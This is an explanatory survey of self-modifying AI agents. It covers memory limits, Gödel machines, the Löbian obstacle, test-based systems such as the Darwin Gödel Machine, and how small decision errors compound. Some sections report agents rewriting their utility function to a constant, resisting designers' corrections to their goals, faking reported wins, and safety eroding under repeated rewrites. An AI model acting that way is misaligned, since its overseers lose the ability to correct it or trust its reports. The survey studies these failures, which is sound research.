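A small example shows how a bit of memory can affect an agent's utility. The agent sees two random bits and, at the next step, is asked for either the first or the second, with equal probability. It receives a utility of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its code always fits into memory, and only the number of bits left for notes varies.

The four possible pairs of bits and two possible questions make eight equally likely cases. An agent with no spare bits can only guess and is right half the time, while one with two spare bits can store the whole pair and always be right.

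With one spare bit, the agent can store the first bit. It is then right in all four cases where the question is about the first bit and in two of the four where it is about the second, so its success rate is 6/8, or 3/4. No method does better. The spare bit has two possible values, and each value leads to one fixed pair of answers, so the agent can answer both questions correctly for at most two of the four pairs of bits. For each of the other two pairs, it can answer at most one question correctly, so it gives at most 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6 correct answers.

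Ambainis, Leung and colleagues (2008), in *Quantum Random Access Codes with Shared Randomness*, study the same task as a message from one person to another, where the sender doesn't know which bit the receiver will need. They prove that if a single bit has to stand for n random bits, the best average success rate is

1/2 + C(n − 1, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋) / 2^n.

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The best method is to store whichever value is in the majority and give that answer to every question. The formula gives a success rate of 3/4 for both two and three bits, but only about 54% for 100 bits, where one bit of memory is little better than guessing.

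Random choices do not improve the average. *Foundations of quantum theory and quantum information applications* notes that a random mixture of fixed methods succeeds at the weighted average of their success rates, which cannot exceed the highest of those rates. The two-button example is different because the agent faces the same situation repeatedly.

### Histories the agent cannot tell apart

Suppose the agent with one spare bit stores the first bit and always answers 0 when asked for the second. If it sees a 0 and then a 1 and is asked for the second bit, it answers 0, although anyone with the full history would answer 1. Answering 1 instead would not improve its chances, because a 0 followed by another 0 is just as likely and leaves the same bit in memory, and 1 would be wrong in that case.

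The same must happen to every agent with limited memory that runs long enough. A memory of l bits can have at most 2^l different contents. If each observation is one bit, there are 2^(l+1) possible sequences of observations after l + 1 steps, so at least two of them can lead to the same contents. From then on, the agent cannot treat the two differently.

An agent with unlimited memory can choose the best action separately for each history, so a policy that is best in advance can also be best after every history. With limited memory, a change to the program that helps after one history may do harm after another. An observer who stops the agent halfway and looks at the full history may therefore find a better program for the remaining steps. The designer's program may still have been the best choice in advance, because the designer had to choose before knowing which history would occur.

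### Illustration: deleting the learning code

In a second example, an agent has 1,000 bits of memory. Its learning code takes up 500 bits and its acting code 200, which leaves 300 for data. If it chooses a successor without the learning code, the successor has 800 bits for data but cannot learn.

The acting code could use the extra 500 bits as working memory to compare more options before each action, even though they contain no new knowledge at first. Or the agent could fill them with results worked out from what it already knows, and save operations at each step by looking up those results instead of recalculating them.

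Whether the agent should delete its learning code depends on how much the environment will change. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left, all of equal weight. With the code, it would earn a reward of 0.6 per step, because it adapts to any change. Without the code, it would earn 0.8 per step until the environment changes and 0.1 afterwards. If nothing changes, the agent earns 80 without the code and 60 with it. If the change comes after 50 steps, the agent without the code earns 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.1 = 45. Deletion is better if the environment stays the same for at least 72 of the 100 steps.

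Deleting the learning code is hard to reverse, because the successor can restore it only if the acting code includes a way to do so. The deletion also removes the means of noticing that it was a mistake. The formula for V accounts for this loss because it includes the value of all later steps, but an agent that estimates this value itself could easily get it wrong.

Some researchers argue that limited memory is a reason to keep learning. According to the "big world hypothesis", the world is so much larger than the agent that it cannot store a complete solution, so it does better to keep adapting to its current situation. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal if its goal is "interactivity". Roughly, an agent has high interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but becomes predictable given its past behaviour.

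This result does not settle the example, because the proof uses a version of interactivity in which an agent that stops updating its predictions scores zero, so the goal rewards continued learning. With an ordinary utility function, stopping may be the better choice. Lewandowski and colleagues observe that earlier work on universal agents, including Orseau and Ring's embedded version, did not study learning under limited capacity. The definition allows an agent to learn or to stop, but gives no general rule for when learning is worth the space it takes.

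### Could fixed code do the same?

A fixed program with writable data can imitate any self-modifying program. The fixed program, called an interpreter, stores the other program's instructions as data, reads them one at a time and carries them out. When the imitated program changes its own instructions, the interpreter changes only its data. One might therefore object that an agent never needs to change its code.

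Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, compare two idealised computers with unlimited memory, one with a fixed program and one that keeps its program in memory, where the program can alter it. They prove that if one computer can recognise a set of strings in time proportional to some function T(n), where n is the length of the input, so can the other, so letting the program alter itself saves at most a constant factor in time. They write an interpreter that lets the fixed-program computer imitate the other, and show that each imitated instruction takes a proportional amount of time. In the other direction, they replace each instruction of the fixed program with at most six instructions for the computer with the alterable program.

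The objection is therefore correct if a constant-factor slowdown does not matter, as for an agent without a deadline. The slowdown would not matter much for asymptotic bounded optimality either, which allows a faster machine to make up for it.

Under fixed limits, an interpreter can use a considerable share of the agent's time and memory. Suppose it takes up 300 bits and needs 10 operations to carry out each imitated one. With a limit of t = 1,000 operations per step, the imitated program gets only 100. In the agent with 1,000 bits, the interpreter, the learning code and the acting code would leave no room for data. After deleting the learning code, the agent would have 500 bits for data, compared with 800 without the interpreter.

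The agent also does not need its own interpreter, because the machine that runs it already executes whatever instructions are in the agent's memory. The machine's own workings do not count towards t or l.

An agent with fixed code and writable data still modifies itself in Orseau and Ring's sense, because its successor contains different data. Their memory limit covers code and data together, with no distinction between the two. The best program may well never change most of its instructions, if changing them would bring no benefit.

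Whether a program needs to change its own instructions also depends on the machine. The second of Cook and Reckhow's computers has no instruction for reading a memory cell whose address the program has calculated. To read such a cell, a program must write the address into one of its own instructions and then run that instruction. Looking something up in a long table therefore requires a program to modify itself on this computer, whereas most other machines do it with a single instruction.

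### What the definition leaves open

Orseau and Ring do not explain how to find the best program. A memory of 1,000 bits has about 10^301 possible contents, far too many to test one by one, even if a designer could calculate the value of each. Russell and Subramanian find optimal programs, but only for agents that run ready-made procedures in a fixed order and work in separate episodes, like the letters in the sorting machine.

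The two papers also limit how much worse such agents can be when their procedures are learned from examples. If each learned procedure is at most ε worse than the best one with the same running time, and the estimate of its quality is wrong by at most η, then with high probability the resulting program is at most ε + 2η worse than the optimal one. Neither paper gives a comparable result for programs that can rewrite themselves freely.

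A second gap is that Orseau and Ring don't specify which default values the machine outputs when a program exceeds a limit. The default action may matter little, but the default successor could determine the agent's whole future. If the successor is an empty program, a single overrun disables the agent permanently, so the best program would leave a wide safety margin. If the successor is the old program in its original state, a deterministic program will exceed the limit again whenever it receives the same observation.

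Russell and Subramanian's machine avoids this by letting an unfinished calculation continue. With t = 1,000, a calculation of 2,500 operations would finish in the third step. Under Orseau and Ring's definition, a program can do the same by dividing the work into parts and writing each intermediate result into its successor. However, these results take up additional bits, and the program must stop calculating in time to write them.

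It is also unclear whether the current program and its successor must fit into the l bits together. If they must, an agent that fills its memory has to overwrite itself piece by piece. It can never hold both versions at once to compare them, and it has no backup if the rewrite fails partway.

The result also depends on the prior. In the example with two bits, suppose the designer believes that the question will be about the first bit 90% of the time. Storing the first bit then has an expected success rate of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. If the question is in fact always about the second bit, this program is right only half the time, while one that stored the second bit would always be right. An agent with enough memory could store both bits and do well whichever one the designer expected, but the less memory it has, the more the designer must decide in advance what to store.

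The best program also depends on the machine. Under a memory limit, one can no longer ignore the extra bits that a program may need on another universal machine. If l is 1,000 and switching machines adds 300 bits, a best program of 900 bits would grow to 1,200 and no longer fit. The second machine would then have a different best program, which might act quite differently. Russell and Subramanian speculate that designs that are good in their asymptotic sense will remain good over a fairly wide range of machines, as long as the machine is neither so small that minor changes in speed or size alter the best design nor so powerful that it can calculate the perfect decision.

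## Rewriting only after a proof of improvement

Orseau and Ring define the best self-modifying program but give it no method for choosing a successor. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has one, which is to rewrite itself only after finding a proof that the rewrite is worth more than carrying on as before. Schmidhuber (2003) named it in *Gödel Machines* after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about itself.

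### How a Gödel machine works

The machine's initial program has two parts. The initial problem solver chooses the actions and can be any existing method, such as Q-learning or AIXItl. The proof searcher looks for a better program. The two parts share the computer's time. Schmidhuber counts the time taken by every machine operation, so the environment may change while the machine is still calculating.

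The machine's goal is a utility function u, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of its life at time T:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)].

The machine may not know T in advance, and some actions may postpone it. Any operation spent on proofs comes out of this lifetime.

The proof searcher uses a formal logic with axioms about the machine and its situation:

- Hardware axioms describe how each operation changes the contents of memory.
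- Initial-state axioms list the machine's own starting program, bit by bit.
- Environment axioms restrict how the environment can respond. They may require only that the responses follow some computable probability distribution, or they may describe the environment completely.
- Reward and utility axioms specify what each operation costs, which inputs count as rewards, and how these add up to u.

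These axioms, together with arithmetic and probability theory, make it possible to prove facts about the machine's future, such as a lower bound on its remaining lifetime.

1. The searcher runs a small program, called a proof technique, that writes a proof line by line. It can add only axioms, consequences of earlier lines, and observed contents of the machine's memory, so every line follows from the axioms and observations.
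2. The proof technique also writes a candidate program that could take over.
3. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof has the form

   u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).

4. If it does, and t₁ has not yet passed, the machine waits until t₁ and hands control to the candidate. The candidate may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher, except for a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

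The machine does not need to calculate either utility, because it only has to prove which is higher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the few operations the change takes. Schmidhuber also imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should leave now and work out the details on the way. The machine can also replace its utility function if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one.

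AIXItl, by contrast, searches for proofs only once, before its first action.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's theorem applies to any formalisable utility function u and assumes that the axioms are consistent. Whenever the machine switches to a rewrite after proving that it is an improvement, switching has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. Not switching means continuing the search, so its utility already includes every rewrite the machine would find later. The same holds for rewrites of rewrites, since u covers the rest of the machine's life.

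Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal, even though a better program may exist. Suppose the present program would earn 500 over the rest of its life if never rewritten, candidate A would earn 600, and candidate B would earn 900. If the searcher would soon find a proof for B, waiting would earn nearly 900, so the machine cannot prove that it should switch to A. If the searcher would never find a proof for B or any other rewrite, waiting would earn only 500, so switching to A is globally optimal even though B would earn more.

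The guarantee therefore depends on the proof searcher, the utility function and the axioms. Consistent axioms can be false. If they describe a memory chip as never failing, but the real chip sometimes fails, the machine may validly prove from them that a harmful rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine should treat its hardware as error-prone and prove only that statements hold with a certain probability.

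*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) transfers the theorem's guarantee to a program that improves itself by introspection, after adding an axiom system and a utility function that the program can read but not change.

### The cost of searching for proofs

Searching for proofs can reduce the total reward a machine earns. For example, a machine might have a lifetime of 1,000,000 operations and spend half of them on the search. Its problem solver needs 1,000 operations to earn a reward of 1. If the machine never finds a useful proof, it earns a total of 500, whereas the problem solver alone would have earned 1,000.

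Suppose the searcher finds a rewrite that takes 10,000 operations, doubles the solver's speed and deletes the proof searcher. If this happens after 200,000 operations, the machine has earned 100 and will earn another 1,580, for a total of 1,680. If it happens after 800,000 operations, the machine has earned 400 and will earn only another 380. Its total of 780 is less than it would have earned without a proof searcher. The rewrite still meets the condition, because the condition compares only future earnings, and continuing the search would bring in only about 100 more.

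A useful rewrite may also have no proof at all. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and has a computable list of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited resources must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and that a realistic one must also ignore those whose proofs take too much time or space. He thinks this should not worry us, since humans cannot do much without a proof either. But people often adopt a new method because it has worked well in trials, and a Gödel machine cannot do so unless its axioms let it derive a proof from the results.

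Even when a short proof technique exists, finding it can take very long. The initial searcher gives each technique w a share P(w) of its time, which shrinks exponentially with the technique's length. It works in phases. In phase i, it runs every technique with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i) for 2^i · P(w) operations. A technique that needs f operations on its own therefore succeeds after a total of about

f / P(w)

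operations. Because P(w) does not depend on the size of the problem, Schmidhuber can treat 1/P(w) as a constant, and the search is optimal up to this constant factor.

However, the constant may be too large for the search to be practical. With 16 possible instructions, a technique of 10 instructions gets a 16^(−10) share of the search's operations. If the technique needs 1,000 operations on its own, the search takes about 10^15 operations, or 13 days at a billion operations per second. If a technique of 20 instructions also needs 1,000 operations, the search takes about 38 billion years.

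Schmidhuber replies that a Gödel machine, unlike AIXItl, can rewrite its searcher and so reduce the constant. Later searches can also reuse techniques that have already succeeded. But the machine has to find the first useful proof with its initial searcher, and these gains come only after that.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Proofs about a successor are especially difficult if the successor will also act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They named the problem the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

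Fallenstein and Soares consider a simpler agent that makes a single decision. The agent has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof, in some formal theory T, that the alternative has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent follows the suggestion if the proof is valid and otherwise takes the default action.

A designer can easily see that this agent does at least as well as the default:

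1. The agent takes either the default action or one that is provably at least as good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the agent's action is at least as good as the default.

Suppose the agent now considers a successor with the same design and the same theory T. To approve it, the agent must carry out the designer's argument within T. Step 1 follows easily from the successor's code, but T cannot prove step 2 if T is consistent. Step 2 implies that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 does not equal 1, this means that T never proves 0 = 1, so T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

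By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it can already prove. The agent therefore can't prove in general that its successor's proofs are reliable, even if the successor is an exact copy.

The agent also can't avoid this obstacle by using a theory that has its own reliability as an axiom. By Löb's theorem, a theory that asserts "whatever this theory proves is true" proves every statement, including false ones. Fallenstein and Soares give an informal version of this failure, called the procrastination paradox. An agent's only goal is that someone presses a button at some point. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its successor will either press it or have a valid argument that a later successor will, so the button gets pressed either way. Every successor reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. An agent that uses an ordinary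 theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't prove that its own theory is reliable, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button at once.

An agent can still make some rewrites despite this obstacle. If it can calculate exactly what its successor will do, it can judge those actions directly, without relying on a general claim about the successor's proofs. But simulating a successor usually takes at least as long as running it. An agent with a time limit can therefore check small changes this way, such as a faster multiplication routine, but not a successor whose advantage is that it will think for much longer.

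### Partial solutions

One solution uses a series of ever stronger theories. T₀ is ZFC, and each theory Tₙ₊₁ adds the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, since each successor also reasons with a weaker theory than its predecessor.

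They consider another result more promising. There is an infinite series of theories that prove only true statements, and each theory can prove that the next one is reliable about certain claims. These claims have the form "for every time ℓ, condition ψ holds", where a program can check ψ for any given ℓ. For example, ψ could be that the agent has not destroyed the world by time ℓ. Because the series is infinite, the agent can justify an endless sequence of rewrites.

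Comparisons of expected utility can also take this form if there is a discount factor. The agent adds up utilities to some finite time and then bounds how much the remaining steps could add. Because of discounting, this bound can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a late enough time.

Fallenstein and Soares could not transfer their solution to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine must prove that switching is strictly better than continuing, and continuing means remaining a machine that acts on proofs in T. The machine cannot prove in T that T is consistent. If T were inconsistent, every statement would be provable in T, and the machine might happen to approve the best possible program. Unless the machine can rule this out, it cannot prove that switching is strictly better.

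This argument does not contradict Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which covers only rewrites for which the machine has found a proof, but there may be very few of them. He gives an example that avoids this difficulty, in which a machine starts with AIXItl as its problem solver in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. The machine can prove that it should stop AIXItl's long setup phase and press the lever, because the setup earns nothing and even a perfect program later could not recover the lost rewards. In more complex environments, a later program might make up for the delay, and the proof would have to rule this out.

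Agents that work with probabilities may avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to them. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors, but the paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. However, Fallenstein and Soares mention an earlier system that used probabilities to avoid the obstacle and still ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

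Limited resources add a separate problem. Yudkowsky notes in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post that introduced the 2013 paper, that the paper does not even partly solve the case of bounded agents. Such agents cannot find the best successor, and accepting any that is good enough is too weak a standard. He also considers Schmidhuber's condition for switching underspecified. A commenter objected that so many AI designs are possible that work on a single one is unlikely to matter. The reply was that researchers need some formal model, even an unrealistic one, before they can say exactly what it lacks.

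### Hibbard's finite universe

In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard argues that agents can avoid the problem. Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to theories that include arithmetic with infinitely many numbers. According to current physics, our universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information, so it has a finite number of possible states. If histories also have a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible environments, policies and agent programs.

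A theory about finitely many objects can replace "for every x" with a list of cases. If a switch has only the positions a, b and c, "the lamp works in every position" becomes "it works in a, it works in b, and it works in c". Hibbard concludes that a theory of our universe can be consistent, complete and decidable, meaning a program can settle every question in its language by checking cases. An agent that used this theory would not need the arithmetic that leads to Löb's theorem.

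This shows that the problem need not arise in principle, but it does not give the agent a usable method. A memory of 400 bits has 2^400 possible contents, about 2.6 × 10^120, so a statement about all of them, written out as a list, has more cases than the universe has bits. An agent that checks one case per operation can cover a memory of at most 9 bits in one interaction step if its time limit is t = 1,000, and at most 29 bits if t = 10^9.

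Real agents would therefore need shortcuts. Checking one by one that a + b = b + a for all pairs of 64-bit numbers takes 2^128 additions, while a general proof fits on a page. An agent would also need general arguments to approve a successor that acts on proofs, and such arguments can bring back the original difficulty. Löb's theorem also has a version for reasoners that can write and check only proofs of limited length. Hibbard thinks the more serious problems are inaccurate models of the environment and limits on memory and on the speed of reasoning in real time.

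### Replacing proofs with tests

Another response is to test each rewrite instead of requiring a proof. Schmidhuber did this before he proposed the Gödel machine. His success-story algorithm undoes changes to a learner's program if rewards do not come in faster afterwards.

The best-known recent system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new tool may help one language model and confuse another. Their system begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program code that gives it tools and instructions. The model stays the same throughout, and only the code changes. Each round has four steps:

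1. The system selects an agent from an archive. Agents with high scores and few descendants have a better chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it shows that it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most successful agents attempt up to 200 in total.
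4. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds with two sets of tasks. SWE-bench consists of problems in existing software projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, and the share of Polyglot tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure that makes several attempts and picks the best.

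The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both. A Gödel machine's proof must cover the rest of its lifetime, not only the next step, for a similar reason. Without the archive, a bad rewrite made later improvements harder. Progress also soon slowed without self-modification.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced later in 2025, therefore judges agents by their descendants. Suppose agent A solves 8 of 10 tasks, but A and its descendants together solve only 30 of 100. Agent B solves 5 of 10, but B and its descendants solve 60 of 100. The system is more likely to choose B for the next rewrite. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this long-term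 potential could simulate a Gödel machine. The real system has to estimate it from a small number of tests.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more evidence to use in each rewrite. Earlier systems showed the agent a record of one failure. The Mendel machine can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. Liu and colleagues compared it with the Huxley machine, giving each machine the same language model, 200 test runs and 24 rewrites.

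| System | Language model | Tasks | Before | After | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | about 2 weeks |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench | 68.3% | 73.3% | 93 hours |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench | 68.3% | 78.3% | 96 hours |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 44 hours |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% | 40 hours |

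The Huxley and Mendel runs used eight H100 graphics processors, so 96 hours is 768 processor-hours. The final scores of the Darwin and Mendel machines can't be compared fairly, because the newer language model solved 68.3% of the SWE-bench tasks before any rewriting. Huxley and Mendel differ by only 3 of 60 tasks on SWE-bench, or 5 percentage points, and a score of about 75% on 60 randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. Their difference on Polyglot is much larger.

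Other systems change what the agent can rewrite or how its rewrites are tested. In the Darwin machine, the rules for selecting and archiving agents are fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), AIDE², also from 2026, keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent. Hiding the evaluation makes it harder for a rewrite to succeed merely by fitting the test.

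### What testing cannot guarantee

A Gödel machine's proof covers every future that its axioms allow, including the effects of later rewrites, whereas a test covers only a sample of tasks. A rewrite that does well on the test may make the agent worse at other tasks. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the agent that the Huxley machine had developed on Polyglot solved 13.3% of the tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, while the original agent solved 16.7%. The Mendel machine's agent improved to 26.7%, but Liu and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee correct edits either.

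The risk also adds up over many rewrites. If each rewrite that passes the tests has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophic failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 rewrites is about 63%. Yudkowsky prefers proofs for the most dangerous changes, such as those to code that affects how an agent interprets its goals, because this kind of risk accumulates. If the axioms are true, each proved rewrite adds no new chance of error.

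Tests also have to measure the right properties. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent better at programming tasks is also better at rewriting itself, which is plausible because rewriting is a programming task. They warn that if a benchmark omits a property such as safety, repeated rewriting could worsen that property while the agent's score rises.

These systems can test rewrites because programming tasks are short and repeatable. Schmidhuber points out that measuring the value of a behaviour over an agent's whole life would take that whole life, so the agent could test only one behaviour. The Darwin machine also tests each rewrite on a copy in an isolated environment and keeps earlier versions in an archive that the agents do not control. A bad rewrite therefore wastes only some computing time, whereas an agent that overwrites its only copy has no backup.

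## How small decision errors grow when an agent can rewrite itself

An agent can also choose its next program without a proof or a test, as it chooses any other action, by estimating the utility of each option and taking the best one. Being able to rewrite itself does little harm if the agent chooses perfectly and foresees the effects of each rewrite, but even tiny errors in its choices can eventually make its later versions useless.

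### The Simpleton Gambit

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced a thought experiment about agents modelled on AIXI. The agent can take an action that brings more utility than any other, but doing so turns it into a simpleton, a program that can only repeat some default action. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, a utility maximiser takes the action because it gives the highest possible utility. The danger is that the agent may be wrong about what the action will do.

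For example, suppose the agent expects a total utility of 60 if it declines, 100 if it accepts a genuine offer, and 0 if it accepts a false one. It should accept if the chance that the offer is genuine is above 60%. An agent that puts this chance at 70% when it is really 50% will accept and lose 10 on average. But half the time it ends up with nothing and can't recover. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call such agents mortal, because they can change their code so that it no longer pursues their utility.

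In this thought experiment, the environment can read the agent's code, so it can reward the agent for running a particular program. The 2016 model by Everitt and colleagues excludes this by letting a rewrite matter only through the actions the new program takes.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, every action has two parts:

aₜ = (world action, πₜ₊₁).

The world action affects the environment, and πₜ₊₁ names the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that always names its present policy never modifies itself. At any step, the agent can choose any policy that has a name, such as a program text. Each policy receives the complete history, and memory and computation are unlimited.

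In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead, and its next policy is whichever one is best for that function. This hardly restricts the agent, because it can reach any policy by adopting a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action agrees with that policy and 0 otherwise.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. The text interface has a bug, and the agent discovers that it can type a command that sets its utility function to 1 in every situation. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future:

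- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would go on choosing the actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts the actions that the new policy will actually choose.

In symbols, with uₜ for the present utility function and π for the present policy, the value of an action is

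- E[uₜ₊₁ + γ · V(π)] for the hedonistic agent,
- E[uₜ + γ · V(π)] for the ignorant agent,
- E[uₜ + γ · V(πₜ₊₁)] for the realistic agent.

Suppose that γ = 0.9, that good chess earns 0.5 per step on average, and that the careless chess of an agent with nothing left to win earns 0.1. Counting from the next step, the agents value the command as follows:

| Agent | Value with the command | Value without it | Choice |
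|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 5 | types the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 1 | 5 | keeps playing |

Everitt and colleagues prove that these attitudes hold in general. It is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to adopt the utility function that returns 1. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving that utility, and may be hard to stop. An ignorant agent values every rewrite equally, so it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues expect this of agents whose designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent itself.

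### Why a perfect agent does not deteriorate

The main theorem, which is about realistic agents, assumes that the initial policy is optimal and that neither percepts nor utility depend on the agent's rewrites. Under these assumptions, the initial utility function assigns exactly the same value, at every later step, to the action the current policy chooses and the action the initial policy would have chosen.

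The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far, and consider a successor that would act worse than the initial policy after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so this successor has a lower expected utility than the initial policy, and an optimal agent does not choose it. The same argument applies to each later successor.

The later policies may still differ from the initial one, either by choosing different actions of equal value or by acting terribly in situations the agent will never reach. Hibbard's earlier result required the agent to accept only strict improvements. The theorem does not need this condition, because even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only harmless rewrites.

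A realistic agent protects its initial utility function whether or not that function is good. If the designers want to correct a mistake in it, the agent resists. If they intended the function to change as the agent learns, the agent wants to stop the learning. It may also delete a rule that makes it explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, because this changes the agent's percepts rather than the agent itself.

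### From a tiny error to a total loss

An agent with limited computation will not always find the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) therefore uses the same model to study ε-optimizers, agents whose choices have expected utility within ε of the best achievable. Utility is between 0 and 1 at each step, so total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9.

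Everitt and colleagues' proof fails for such an agent. A perfect agent rejects a successor that loses any utility at all, whereas an ε-optimizer may accept one if the loss looks small enough at the time. Because of discounting, a large loss in the distant future looks small:

1. If the agent's policy at step t falls short of the best achievable future utility by δ on average, this counts for only γ^(t−1) · δ at step 1.
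2. The agent may accept any total loss up to ε at step 1, so γ^(t−1) · δ ≤ ε, which means δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1).

Since the agent cannot lose more than everything, the bound on its expected loss at step t is

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.03 at step 101, 1.5 at step 501 and 11 at step 701. It reaches its ceiling of 100 at about step 918. With γ = 0.9, the bound grows faster and reaches its ceiling of 10 at about step 67.

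Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes within a factor of γ of this bound. It has two actions, a good one that gives a utility of 1 and a bad one that gives 0. Each policy in a long series specifies the next one. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the first 917 policies choose the good action, and all the others choose the bad one. At step 1, this series is worth 99.99 out of a possible 100, so an ε-optimizer may start it. At step 918, the rest of the series is worth 0 out of a possible 100.

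A smaller ε only delays the problem. With γ = 0.99, dividing ε by ten postpones the step at which the loss can reach its ceiling by about 229 steps. To guarantee a loss below 1 at step 10,000, ε would have to be about 2 × 10^(−44).

The bound is also an average over possible histories, and in an unlucky history the loss can come much sooner. Suppose a percept has a probability of 0.0001, and a possible successor acts well unless this percept occurs, in which case it takes the bad action forever. The expected loss is 0.0001 × 99, or just under 0.01, so the agent may choose this successor at step 1. If the percept then occurs, the agent has already lost everything at step 2.

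How much this matters depends on why the designers made the agent discount the future. If they care about step 918 only 0.0001 times as much as about step 1, they lose almost nothing. But designers often discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they still want the agent to keep working. In that case, the agent meets their formal standard but eventually does nothing useful. Without discounting, and with a fixed lifetime, the same two-line argument would limit the loss to ε at every step. Tětek and colleagues leave that case to future work.

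### What self-modification adds

A fixed policy can fail in the same way. Because a policy can depend on the complete history, it can choose the good action 917 times and the bad action from then on, and its value at step 1 is still within 0.01 of the optimum. Tětek and colleagues contrast self-modifying agents with fixed agents that must come within ε of the best achievable value in every situation, not just at the start.

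It is reasonable to assume that a fixed decision procedure stays equally accurate over time. A chess program that searches ten moves ahead, for example, searches just as far in its thousandth game as in its first. But a self-modifying agent can replace its decision procedure, and nothing ensures that the replacement is as accurate. If every successor had to come within ε of the best achievable value when it took over, the losses would not grow.

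Tětek and colleagues also prove an inequality that suggests a remedy. In any situation where the initial policy is still within ε of the best achievable value, returning to it lowers the value by at most ε and may recover much more. An agent that keeps a copy of its initial program could therefore undo the damage with little loss, as long as some part of it still decides to use the copy.

### Errors in utility, belief and discounting

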